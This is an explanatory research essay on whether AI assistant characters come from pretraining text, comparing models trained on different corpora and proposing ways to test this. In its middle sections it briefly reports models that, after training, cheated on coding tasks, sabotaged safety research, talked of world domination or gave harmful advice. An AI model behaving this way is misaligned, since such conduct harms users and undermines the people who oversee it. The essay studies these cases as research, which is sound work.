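# Testing whether AI assistant characters come from the training corpus: comparing models pretrained on different text

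## The claim that assistants are characters learned from text

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Qwen and DeepSeek run on large language models, which are neural networks that predict text. Developers build an assistant in stages. The first and longest is pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next piece of text throughout a very large body of text, called its corpus. A model that has only been pretrained is a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning on example dialogues, followed by preference training, in which the model learns which of two answers people like better. It often ends with reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass some test. Some developers add midtraining, a stage on selected documents at the end of pretraining or just after it. Safety training, which teaches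 an assistant to refuse dangerous requests, for example, mostly happens in post-training.

Safety training seems to work in much the same way on very different models. One explanation is that the models all learned similar characters from similar human text before safety training, and that post-training selects one of those characters.

A base model continues documents. Suppose someone gives it a chat log in which a speaker labelled Human asks for a short poem about language models, and the text breaks off right after the label Assistant. The model will tend to write a poem, even though nobody has trained it to be helpful, because a poem is what comes next in documents like this. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) uses a similar dialogue to show that a base model can already serve as a rudimentary assistant. The paper also describes a 2021 setup in which researchers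 placed fourteen conversations with a helpful Assistant before the user's question.

To continue such a log well, the model needs some estimate of who is speaking, and the same is true of fiction. Marks and colleagues gave a base model a story about Linda, who wants a job reference from her ex-colleague David and does not know that he is after the same job. A believable continuation depends on what each of them wants and knows. A character, or persona, in this sense is a set of traits, values and manner of speech that a model can reproduce consistently as one speaker. The assistant character is the one whose replies a post-trained model writes by default. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* that "persona" has no precise definition yet for language models, and that papers use it interchangeably with "trait" and "role".

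### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describe a persona selection model in which pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters (real people, fictional ones, robots from science fiction) and post-training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. They don't claim the idea is original, and they credit Andreas, janus, Hubinger and colleagues, Shanahan and colleagues, Byrnes and nostalgebraist, who published versions of it between 2022 and 2025.

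The more formal version treats post-training as evidence. After pretraining, the network holds a spread of hypotheses about who the Assistant might be. Each training example pairs an input x with a reply y. Characters who would probably have given that reply gain weight and the others lose it. For two candidate characters A and B, this is Bayes' rule in odds form:

P(A | x, y) / P(B | x, y) = (P(A) / P(B)) × (P(y | x, A) / P(y | x, B))

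Both factors on the right come from pretraining. The corpus determines how plausible each character is as the speaker and what each would be likely to reply. Post-training contributes only the pair x and y.

Suppose a frank expert is four times as likely as a flatterer to correct the user, and each post-training example is a reply that does so. If the corpus made the two characters equally plausible, one example moves the odds to 4 to 1 for the expert. If the corpus made the flatterer nine times as plausible, the flatterer is still ahead after one example, 9 to 4. After five examples, the odds favor the expert by 1,024 to 1 in the first case and about 114 to 1 in the second, so both models end up with the expert. Enough post-training outweighs a difference between corpora on whatever the examples cover. The corpus still influences what the examples leave open, because the model also takes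 on the other traits that the text attached to the winning character.

Those side effects are the best evidence for the model. Researchers who trained a language model to write insecure code found that it also began to express a wish to harm people. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a plain-language summary of the essay, describes a similar case in which Claude learned to cheat on coding tasks and then sabotaged safety research and talked of world domination. The proposed explanation is that people who cheat this way are more often malicious, so training on cheating makes a malicious Assistant more plausible. When the training prompts explicitly asked for cheating, it no longer implied malice, and the wider misbehaviour went away. In a later experiment, *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model only on third-person stories about human characters, and the assistant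 took on traits of the characters who resembled it.

The claim allows for learning in post-training. No character in the corpus knows Anthropic's syntax for calling software tools, so Claude has to learn it later, as a new skill of the same character. The claim also does not require one fixed personality, since what the user writes can change which version of the Assistant appears.

### From one model to many

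Extending this idea from a single network to many gives what can be called the persona-transfer account, which requires several things to be true together.

The claim requires networks with different architectures (the number of layers, how they connect, and the vocabulary) to have been trained on similar human text. This is plausible but hard to check for the most capable systems. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) notes that outsiders cannot search those systems' pretraining corpora.

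The claim also requires similar text to produce similar characters inside the networks. There is direct evidence for this, much of it from persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that raise or lower a character trait when researchers add them. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) transferred such vectors between Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, using a tool that maps the internal activity of two models onto one shared set of features. The "evil" trait carried over but was expressed differently, making Llama's replies dark and nihilistic and Qwen's manipulative and predatory. The "hallucinating" vector led both models to invent Nobel Prize winners. However, both models had already been through post-training, which could partly explain the match.

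Base models avoid this problem. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) had three of them (Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3 8B) complete metaphors. Given a bare opening, the Llama model compared time to anything from a rubber band to a worm. When the opening was preceded by "Sure! Happy to help", all three settled on stock images. Every model most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge, but time was a river in 87% of Llama's completions and a thief in 85% of OLMo's and 76% of Qwen's. Four words in an assistant's voice were thus enough to produce assistant-like sameness in models with no post-training, though the models only partly agreed with each other. Metaphors are also very different from values. More relevantly, researchers found an axis of characters in three models, with the Assistant near one end. Anthropic likewise describes post-training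 as choosing one character from an enormous cast.

Similar safety training then has to select a similar character in each network. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) fine-tuned models to show some behaviour in one domain and measured how far it spread to another. For any given pair of domains, the relation between the behaviour's rates in the two domains followed nearly the same line across model families and sizes. We would expect this if the networks shared the same associations between traits.

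If this account is right, safety training that works on one architecture should work on others, because it selects from much the same set of characters, and that similarity comes from the corpus. A network trained on sufficiently different text should learn different characters, and the same post-training should then produce a different assistant, at least in the respects that post-training leaves open. Comparing models with different corpora can therefore test the account. Candidates include Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama as released, and small models whose corpora researchers have deliberately edited. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) surveys the work on edited corpora. The account also implies that base models should already contain all the ingredients of the assistant, as *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) explains.

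### Rival explanations

Different assistants do resemble each other. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) put open-ended questions to many models and scored how close the answers were in meaning. Average similarity between different models ranged from 71% to 82%. But even if the persona selection model is right about every network, the persona-transfer account could be wrong about why networks resemble each other. At least three other explanations are worth considering.

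**Post-training creates most of the assistant's behaviour.** On this view, the corpus supplies language and knowledge, and the assistant's conduct comes from what developers teach it afterwards. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families on one of two public sets of example dialogues and tracked the stances they took on contested topics. On immigration, the stance a small Llama model expressed depended on which set it was trained on. With WildChat, the probability of a neutral answer rose by 0.38, and nearly all of the rise came in the first 9% of training. With Alpaca, that probability rose by only 0.01, while the probability of an answer supporting immigration rose by 0.15.

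That result does not separate the two views, because choosing between characters already present would produce the same behaviour. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that, across model families, post-training made models worse stand-ins for human behaviour, and that the gap between a base model and its post-trained version has widened in newer models. This is somewhat more awkward for the claim, since one might have expected the reverse if the assistant is a human-like character. But it is weak evidence, because a single unusual character could easily be a poor guide to people in general.

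There is better evidence against the idea that post-training builds the assistant's character from scratch. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted persona vectors for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) at 17 points during the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B, an open model. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, although humour lagged well behind evil. Vectors from early pretraining still changed the behaviour of the finished assistant. The team found broadly the same pattern in Apertus-8B, which was trained on a different mix of data. At least some of the internal representations that shape an assistant's character therefore form before post-training and survive it.

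Fortier and colleagues instead tried to implant something new. They fine-tuned the Llama base model on about a thousand examples, including one odd food metaphor for each topic, such as time as a sandwich. The model kept describing time as a river. A single example was enough for a stock metaphor that the model already favoured to take hold. Odd metaphors also took hold when they were repeated five to seven times, and commercial post-training repeats its lessons far more often than that. These results suggest that post-training can install new behaviour but amplifies existing behaviour much more easily.

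**Assistants resemble each other because they learned from each other's outputs.** Training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model is called distillation, and it is common. Training on WildChat is an example, since the dataset consists of people's conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Bhatia and colleagues suspect that their models picked up their neutrality from it. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, in The Straits Times, reports a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one project, researchers in Shanghai turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 bilingual examples to further train a Qwen model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax extracted over 16 million exchanges from Claude through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts. This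 is a company's accusation against its competitors, but distillation leaves traces that others can see.

Desai and colleagues asked strong models to name the laboratory behind AI-written text. The best got 98% right for text from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and at most 35% for eight other laboratories. They usually mistook the writing of Moonshot's Kimi K3 for Claude's and that of Alibaba's Qwen3.8 for GPT's, perhaps because of distillation. In *STEMMA* (2026), researchers pressed models about their own identity, and those that named the wrong maker mostly claimed to come from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

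Training on other assistants' outputs is probably the most troublesome rival explanation for any comparison of Chinese and American assistants, because it would produce similar characters even if the original corpora had little in common. It is also hard to separate from the claim that the character is learned from pretraining text, because assistants' writing is now on the web and ends up in pretraining corpora. Fortier and colleagues noticed that the Qwen base model needed less prompting than the others to sound like an assistant, and suggest that its pretraining text may have contained more assistant-style writing. If so, the character would come from the corpus, but from text written by chatbots rather than people.

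**Similar training methods produce similar results whatever the text.** Nearly all these models are transformer networks, and they all learn to predict the next piece of text and share much of their post-training. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) attributes the similarity of their answers to this common design. Some experiments support this explanation. In *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026), researchers trained a Qwen and a Llama model on a fixed pool of human-written answers and changed only how much weight the preferred answers got. In every setting, favouring those answers made both models fit human preferences better and predict human writing worse than equal weights did. The common line in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* would fit this explanation about as well as it fits shared characters. Fortier and colleagues also suspect the training objective. In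 a preliminary check, they found that how often an image appears in the pretraining text does not by itself predict whether the models converge on it.

The same training method can produce different results when the starting models differ. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied reward models, which score an assistant's possible answers during preference training. One developer had used the same preference data to build two of them, one on Google's Gemma and one on Llama. When the question was what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based model gave its top scores to variations of "Love" and the Llama-based one to variations of "Freedom". The pretrained versions of Gemma and Llama already showed a matching split between words about relationships and words about individual achievement. The split persisted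 when Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models with identical data and settings. So the starting model matters, but these results don't establish that its text is the reason, because Gemma and Llama also differ in architecture and vocabulary.

### How complete the model is

Marks and colleagues are "overall unsure how complete" their account is, and they set out a range of views. At one end, the network is like an operating system running a simulation, and the Assistant is like a person inside it, so every goal belongs to the character. At the other end, the network has alien goals of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask. In between, post-training might create a simple mechanism that switches between characters. This mechanism could in effect pursue an aim that none of the characters has, such as keeping the user engaged.

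One of the researchers' own observations does not fit the simplest version of this claim. They wrote a text in which the human user flips a coin to decide between a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes and one that it dislikes, then had the model continue the user's words. The model wrote "heads", which led to the preferred task, 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many variants of the experiment, the base model typically stayed near even odds. The Assistant's preferences had affected text written in the user's voice, so post-training had done more than determine who the Assistant is.

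Their other doubt is whether their model will keep predicting behaviour well in future. Characters come from pretraining, and more post-training might make assistants less like any character in the corpus. Anthropic expects post-training to keep growing, as it did substantially during 2025, but Marks and colleagues did not find that their model predicted behaviour any worse over that year. If its predictions do get worse, a heavily post-trained assistant may show little trace of its corpus, even where an older or smaller assistant from the same developer would have shown it plainly.

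## Deciding in advance what would count for or against the claim

If an assistant shows no trace of its corpus, either the corpus never affected its character or post-training has masked the effect. Researchers can tell these apart only if they decide beforehand what to measure and how large a difference to expect.

### Four meanings of "available"

A character is available to a model if someone can bring the model to play it. This can mean at least four things:

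- Prompting: an instruction, or a few examples in the conversation, brings the character out with no change to the network.
- Default behaviour: the character appears when nobody asks for one.
- Ease of training: a small number of training examples makes the character the default.
- Reversal: post-training has replaced the character with another, and further fine-tuning brings it back.

A model can behave in opposite ways by default and when prompted. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-4B, a small assistant that accepted none of their harmful requests by default. A prompt telling it to accept them raised the rate to 76.1%. They then fine-tuned the model to accept harmful requests, which raised the default rate to 100%, and a prompt telling it to refuse lowered the rate only to 26.2%. Neither prompt fully overrode the default, so a prompting test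 also partly measures the default character. Costa and Vicente use a finer test in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*. They have models answer a questionnaire on moral values while playing different characters, then score how much the answers vary between characters and within each one.

If a model learns a character quickly, that does not show that the corpus taught it, because a few examples can train in behavior that the corpus probably never contained. In *Story Imprinting*, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories, and in 100 of them a helpful character gave subtly harmful advice after an insult. The assistant then gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with a rude user, compared to 0.9% after training on harmless stories alone, and it never did so with a polite user. The researchers also trained in quirks that few people in any corpus have, such as talking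 about bees when told not to do something. It is more informative if two models pretrained on different corpora need different numbers of the same examples to learn a character.

Even then, earlier training can interfere. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on one task with no system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), then on another task under a particular system prompt. In every pair of tasks they tried, the earlier training made the later behaviour spread more widely to other prompts. How easily a released assistant can be trained will therefore partly reflect its earlier post-training, so base models are a cleaner starting point.

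### A strong claim and a weak claim

The strong claim is that a model adopts a default character in proportion to how common that character is in the corpus. If nine in ten of the relevant speakers are official spokesmen, the model starts out with 9 to 1 odds of playing a spokesman. The weak claim is that the corpus only limits which characters post-training can select, so a character's share hardly matters as long as the character is present.

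Anthropic makes a weak version of the claim, that post-training refines the assistant "roughly within the space of existing personas". The formal version by Marks and colleagues is stronger because it gives each candidate character a starting probability, though it does not equate that probability with a share of the text. The persona vectors that Moskvoretskii and colleagues traced through pretraining mainly support the weak claim. An "evil" direction that forms early and still steers the finished assistant shows that the trait is present and can be strengthened or weakened, but not how likely an evil speaker is by default.

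Both claims are hard to define precisely. For the strong claim, it is unclear what to count. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* describes the view that post-training assembles the assistant from fragments of many speakers. If that view is right, an assistant might get its expertise from professionals and its caution from spokesmen, and counting whole speakers would miss this.

The weak claim, by contrast, rules out very little. *Story Imprinting* argues that quirks like the bees are unlikely to match any coherent character from pretraining. A defender could reply that helpful people and bees were both in the corpus. If any combination of familiar parts counts as an existing character, hardly any result could refute the weak claim. A useful test of it would need something that one corpus lacks altogether. The strong claim is more likely to be false, but it is much easier to test.

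### Post-training as a change in the odds

Bayes' rule turns the strong claim into a calculation. As before, each training example multiplies the prior odds between two characters by its likelihood ratio. With logarithms, the multiplication becomes addition, so if that ratio is L for each of n examples:

log-odds after training = log-odds before training + n × ln L

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so 0 means no preference.

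In an invented example, the odds of a helpful professional over an official spokesman are 9 to 1 under corpus A and 1 to 9 under corpus B. Researchers train one model on each corpus and give both the same post-training, in which each example multiplies the odds of the professional by 1.5. Since ln 1.5 is about 0.405, 20 examples add about 8.11 to each model's log-odds.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
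| Log-odds for the professional before post-training | +2.20 | −2.20 |
| Log-odds after 20 examples | 10.31 | 5.91 |
| Probability of the professional after 20 examples | 99.997% | 99.7% |
| Examples needed to reach 99% | 6 | 17 |
| Opposite examples needed, after those 20, for the spokesman to lead | 26 | 15 |

Both models now write as the professional more than 99% of the time. In 1,000 replies, we would expect about three from the spokesman in model B and none in model A, a difference that is easy to miss. But the gap between the models is still 4.39 in log-odds, because post-training on the same examples added the same amount to both. Near-equal default behaviour therefore does not refute an effect of the corpus.

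Ease of training and reversal are better measures because they still show the gap. Model B needs 11 more examples than model A to reach 99%, and 11 fewer opposite examples to fall back. If further training on something unrelated removed the effect of 15 of the 20 examples, model A would still write as the professional 98.6% of the time, and model B only 46%.

There is good evidence that models behave roughly like this when the examples are in the prompt. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 example exchanges in which the assistant answered as, say, a psychopath or a moral nihilist would. They then read off the probability that the next answer would match the character, and fitted this formula:

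log-odds = b + γ × N^(1−α) + a × m

Here b is the starting log-odds, N is the number of examples, and m is how strongly the researchers add a vector for the character to the model's internal activity. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. Adding the vector therefore works like changing the prior. The formula's predictions on held-out data correlated with the model's behaviour at 0.98, and it predicted well how many examples it takes for the character to become the more likely one.

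The exponent means that each further example adds less evidence than the one before. In the invented case, if the evidence grew with the square root of the number of examples, 20 examples would add 1.81 to the log-odds, leaving model A at 98% and model B at 41%. Reaching 99% would take 35 examples for model A and 281 for model B. The gap in log-odds would still be 4.39, but closing it would take 246 extra examples instead of 11. Researchers should therefore measure the whole learning curve in each model before they translate a number of examples into a difference between corpora.

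Other people have suggested similar measures. *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, a forum essay, proposes measuring a process's complexity by how long a learner takes to learn it, and treats pretraining as the bias that makes some characters quick to learn. In the comments on Marks and colleagues' essay, a reader suggested counting the bits of evidence needed to raise a hypothesis to a given probability. In the invented case, the two corpora are 6.3 bits apart.

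### Where the calculation could go wrong

Marks and colleagues call the view that fine-tuning simply conditions a predictive model on new evidence "somewhat too strong" for what researchers have observed. In their coin-flip experiment, Claude's preferences affected text in the user's voice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also always changed the subject when they gave it the opening of a document on making anthrax, even though the text was not a conversation with an assistant. Researchers have also found internal features that exist only after post-training, often connected to refusals, though in one study these made up less than 1% of the total. And small models fine-tuned on difficult chess puzzles seem to have learned skills they previously lacked. If post-training does more than reweight existing characters, it could shrink the gap of 4.39 or remove it. The calculation only shows what to look for,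 and experiments are needed to find out whether the gap survives.

The calculation also assumes that an example is equally strong evidence in both models, which may be false. If the spokesmen in corpus B are often helpful, a helpful reply is weaker evidence of who is speaking. With a factor of 1.2 instead of 1.5, model B would write as the professional only 81% of the time after 20 examples. So both what a corpus's characters tend to say and how common they are can matter, and a simple comparison of two models would not separate these effects.

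A more serious complication is that a fast reversal might mean either that the corpus favoured another character or just that the model had a lot of post-training. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) found that moving a model back to an earlier stage of its training produced a lower training loss than moving it forward to a later one, for every model and dataset tested. This fits the idea that the corpus continues to influence the model. But according to *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), the same research also found that models trained on more well-behaved examples deteriorated faster when fine-tuned on bad ones. The odds calculation predicts the opposite, since 40 examples should take longer to undo than 20. Researchers should therefore give both models the same amount of post-training, and ideally repeat the test with a different amount.

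*Story Imprinting* suggests a useful cross-check. It fine-tuned Kimi-K2.6 on 4,000 stories about helpful characters and 4,000 about dismissive ones. When told not to do something, one kind of character talked about bees and the other about crows. The assistant then showed the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of test conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10%. Repeating this with stories about professionals and spokesmen would show which of the two each model's assistant resembles more, even if both assistants behave the same by default. The effect also appeared in a DeepSeek base model, but it was substantially weaker when the stories were mixed with text like that used in pretraining.

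### What each explanation predicts

The table applies to two models with the same architecture and post-training but different pretraining corpora. The last three columns cover the rival explanations: that post-training creates the character, that assistants copy each other's outputs, and that similar training methods produce similar results whatever the text.

| Measure | Corpus, strong claim | Corpus, weak claim | Post-training creates it | Copying | Similar methods |
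|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The rarer character in a corpus needs more prompting | Works for any character in the corpus | Depends on what the model knows, with no bearing on its default | An assistant-like character comes easily to a model that read chatbot text | Same range of characters, apart from facts found in only one corpus |
| Default behaviour | Differs after light post-training, and after heavy post-training only where the examples leave room | Same, unless one corpus lacks the character | Same | Most alike in models that learned from the same assistant | Same |
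| Ease of training | Differs in line with corpus shares | Differs only if one corpus lacks the character | Same | An assistant-like character needs fewer examples in a model that read chatbot text | Same |
| Reversal | Each model falls back towards the commonest character in its own corpus | Each falls back to some character in its corpus | Any loss is alike in both, with no pull towards the corpus | Falls back to the copied assistant only if the corpus contained its text | Both fall back at the same speed to the same character |

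Default behaviour is the easiest to measure but the worst at distinguishing the explanations. Ease of training and ease of reversal are much better. If the models matched on both, that would count against the strong claim, but it would not show whether the cause was post-training or similar training methods. To find out, researchers would have to keep the corpus fixed and change the post-training. The assistants should then differ if post-training creates the character, and stay alike if training methods in general do.

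A test of the corpus should use questions about values and conduct, because every explanation predicts similarity in how these networks work. In the comments on Marks and colleagues' essay, one reader bet that a language model trained on an alien civilisation's text would have more in common with our models than our models have with people. For example, both would write a whole file of code in one go without getting tired, and both would begin each session with no memory of the last. Another reader answered that a model trained only on Klingon text could not predict how a human would respond to a moral dilemma. They could both be right, since the first reader's examples are about how the models work rather than what they value.

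### Stating the size of the difference beforehand

Researchers can easily make the persona-transfer account fit any result by attributing similar behavior in two assistants to overlap between their corpora and different behavior to differences between the corpora. Large corpora do overlap, so the first explanation will nearly always sound plausible.

A commenter raised a similar objection to the persona selection model itself. The malice that followed training on insecure code seems to fit it, but if the network had stayed harmless, one could have said that this fit too, because most people who write insecure code are just careless. Marks replied that the vulnerabilities in the training examples looked deliberate, and that comparing the network with itself before fine-tuning cancels out how common malicious people were to begin with. This is a good answer for that experiment, but it doesn't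 help with comparisons between corpora, which are meant to measure how common each character was to begin with. The commenter wanted surprising predictions made in advance, and comparisons between corpora need them even more.

The prediction can account for overlap between the corpora. Suppose 90% of the text about the two characters is the same in both corpora and treats them evenly, while the remaining 10% favours the professional by 9 to 1 in the first corpus and the other character by 9 to 1 in the second. The professional then has a share of 54% in the first corpus and 46% in the second. The expected gap falls from 4.39 to 0.32, which is less than one training example's worth and too small for most experiments to detect. We would learn almost nothing from finding no difference between two such models, and that result would not support the account.

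Before running the test, researchers should write down how common the relevant characters are in each corpus, what gap between the models this implies, the smallest gap their experiment could detect, and which result would count against the claim. In the original invented case, the strong claim predicts that model B needs 11 more examples than model A. If model B needs only one or two more, and the experiment is precise enough to tell, the strong claim is wrong for these corpora. The overlap between the corpora can't explain the smaller gap, because the prediction already accounted for it. If researchers can't calculate an expected gap, they can at least commit to its direction and a minimum size.

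Numerical predictions of this kind seem feasible. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* found that a behaviour's rates in two domains often fall on a straight line when plotted on a probit scale, which stretches out percentages near 0 and 100. Researchers could fit such a line to some models and then predict where a new model will fall. However, the slope depended on which layers of the network the researchers trained, and for unsafe behaviour it was steeper for early layers than for later ones. Researchers who want to attribute a difference to the corpus therefore have to fix such choices in advance too.

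## Finding out what a model was trained on

To predict a gap between two models, researchers need to know how common each kind of character was in the text each model was trained on. For most well-known models, nobody outside the developer knows this. Labels such as "Chinese" for Qwen and DeepSeek or "English" for Llama mostly describe the developer's location or intended users, which don't reliably indicate what is in the corpus. For example, *Trillion 7B Technical Report* (2025) describes a model aimed at Korean speakers but trained on a corpus that was 85% English and 10% Korean.

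### What developers disclose

The table lists what Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek have disclosed about some of their corpora. Developers measure a corpus in tokens, the words or parts of words that a model reads as single units. The Llama entries are Meta's statements, which Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) quote in *Data Mixture Inference*. The Qwen entries come from *Qwen Technical Report* by Bai, Bai and colleagues (2023), *Qwen2 Technical Report* by Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024), *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) and Alibaba Cloud's release announcement, *Qwen3.5*. The DeepSeek entry comes from The Decoder's news article *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*.

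| Model | Corpus | Language shares |
|---|---|---|
| Llama (2023) | 82% web pages; 4.5% each from the code site GitHub, Wikipedia and books; 4.5% scientific papers and Stack Exchange | Mainly English, with Wikipedia in 20 languages |
| Llama 3 (2024) | Over 30 languages besides English | More than 5% non-English |
| Qwen (2023) | Up to 3 trillion tokens, including instruction data | "A significant portion" in English and Chinese, no figures |
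| Qwen2 (2024) | 7 trillion tokens, about 30 languages; Qwen models wrote some of the text | Undisclosed |
| Qwen2.5 (2024) | 18 trillion tokens, 29 languages; Qwen2 models wrote some of the text | Undisclosed |
| Qwen3 (2025) | 36 trillion tokens, 119 languages; Qwen2.5 models wrote trillions of tokens | Undisclosed |
| Qwen3.5 (2026) | 201 languages, no total in the announcement | "Enriched" Chinese and English, no figures |
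| DeepSeek-V4 (2026) | 32 trillion tokens for the Flash model and 33 trillion for Pro, no datasets named | More multilingual text, no figures reported |

*It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) describes the Qwen2.5 base model's corpus as primarily Chinese. It cites no source, and none of the Qwen reports supports the claim. The Qwen2.5 report gives no language shares. The closest thing to support is the remark by Bai and colleagues about the first Qwen, which groups English and Chinese together.

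The description could still be true, but Bladon and Bent's argument partly depends on it. Their Qwen base model did not favour China, and they take this as evidence that Chinese pretraining text does not produce pro-China answers. If most of the corpus was English, we would expect a neutral base model anyway.

Even a good description of a model family may not fit every model in it. Yang and colleagues trained most of the Qwen2 models on a 7-trillion-token corpus, but the smallest on 12 trillion tokens, gathered by relaxing their quality threshold. Models trained on similar amounts of text can also retain different amounts of it. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports a large gap between its Flash and Pro models on knowledge questions and attributes it to Pro's greater size.

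OLMo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, and Apertus, a multilingual model from Switzerland, have public training corpora, so anyone can search the text and count what it contains. OLMo 3 also has public snapshots from throughout pretraining, which let Moskvoretskii and colleagues trace when its persona vectors formed. The two models differ in tokenizer and training recipe as well as training text, though, so comparing them directly would not isolate the effect of the corpus.

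### Estimating language shares from a tokenizer

Hayase and colleagues found a way to estimate each language's share of the training data without the developer's help. Their method uses the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, which is often public even when the model isn't.

Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. The developer runs a program that splits a large sample of text into single bytes, which in English text are single letters. The program merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens into a new token, counts again, and repeats this tens of thousands of times. The finished tokenizer lists the merges in order, so it shows which pair was most frequent at each step. This depends on the mixture of languages in the sample.

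Suppose, in an invented example, that a sample contains only English and Spanish, and that three pairs occur this often per 1,000 characters:

| Pair | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| t + h | 30 | 0 |
| d + e | 10 | 25 |
| i + n | 24 | 6 |

If s is the English share of the mixture, the pair t + h occurs 30s times, d + e occurs 25 − 15s times, and i + n occurs 6 + 18s times. If the tokenizer's first merge is t + h, then 30s must be at least 25 − 15s, so English makes up at least 55.6% of the mixture. If the second merge is d + e, then 25 − 15s must be at least 6 + 18s, which narrows the English share to between 55.6% and 57.6%.

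The real method does the same with many languages and thousands of merges. For every merge m and every competing pair p, it requires

α₁c₁(m) + α₂c₂(m) + … ≥ α₁c₁(p) + α₂c₂(p) + …

where α₁ is the share of the first language and c₁ is how often a pair occurs in a sample of that language after all the earlier merges. The samples are not the developer's own text, so usually no set of shares satisfies every inequality. The method picks the shares that violate them least.

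Hayase and colleagues tested this method on tokenizers they had trained on known mixtures. With ten languages, the typical error was about 0.015 percentage points. It rose to about 1.7 points when they used Wikipedia samples to analyse tokenizers trained on general web text, which is still small enough to tell a mainly Chinese sample from a mainly English one. However, the method measures shares in bytes, and a Chinese character usually takes three bytes while an English letter takes one.

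The bigger problem is that a tokenizer only reveals the text its developer used to build it. For the first Llama, the method gave 23% books and 11% web pages, whereas Meta reported 4.5% books and 82% web pages for the model's corpus. Hayase and colleagues suspect that Meta built the tokenizer from a different mixture. For Llama 3's tokenizer, Meta copied the first 100,000 merges from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 tokenizer and added 27,744. The method estimates that 48.5% of the text behind the added merges was non-English, but Meta reported only a little over 5% for Llama 3's corpus.

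Qwen has the same problem. Bai and colleagues started from OpenAI's vocabulary and added common Chinese characters and words, along with some from other languages. Qwen2 and Qwen3 kept that tokenizer. We could learn something from its merges about OpenAI's text and Alibaba's choices in 2023, but nothing about the 36 trillion tokens used to train Qwen3 two years later. Qwen3.5 has a larger vocabulary, of 250,000 tokens instead of 150,000, so its tokenizer might be worth examining.

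Membership inference, the attempt to work out from a model's behaviour whether a given document was in its corpus, does not solve this problem. Hayase and colleagues cite a survey in which many of these methods did little better than chance when the developer had removed duplicate documents, as developers commonly do.

### Why language is a poor stand-in for speakers

The persona-transfer account is about characters, so testing it requires knowing who is speaking in a corpus and how they behave. Two corpora with identical language shares could differ enormously in this. Even if we knew that a corpus was 40% Chinese, we wouldn't know whether that text came mostly from officials, novelists or people arguing about football. A corpus can also contain a lot of English text from Chinese state media.

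Developers change the mix of speakers on purpose. For Qwen2.5, Alibaba used its earlier Qwen2 assistants to sort documents by topic. It then included less e-commerce, social media and entertainment text, and more text on technology, science and academic research. If social media made up 40% of a corpus and a developer kept a quarter of it, its share would fall to about 14%. If the developer did this evenly across languages, each language's share would stay the same, but the corpus would contain far fewer people chatting and joking, and relatively more people explaining things. For Qwen3, Alibaba labelled over 30 trillion tokens by educational value, field, domain and safety, and used the labels to filter and mix the text. Chinese rules on training data may have led to the removal of other speakers.

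Developers' choices about which kinds of text to favour may affect an assistant's character more than the language of its corpus does. If American and Chinese developers both favour textbooks and scientific papers, their models might learn a similar character, a patient expert, from text in different languages.

A tokenizer is not much help in finding out which characters appeared in a model's training text. In the tests by Hayase and colleagues, the typical error rose to about 1.3 percentage points for five kinds of English text, such as books, Wikipedia and code, because these kinds share most of their vocabulary. Text portraying a helpful professional would be much harder to tell from text portraying an evasive spokesman.

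If the corpus is open, researchers can label a random sample of its documents by kind of speaker. With a sample of 1,000 documents, they can estimate the share of a speaker who accounts for 10% of documents to within about two percentage points. A character found in one document in 10,000 would probably not appear in that sample, so rare characters need a targeted search. Because documents vary in length and a model learns from every token, it makes sense to weight each document by its token count.

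### Assistant transcripts in the corpus

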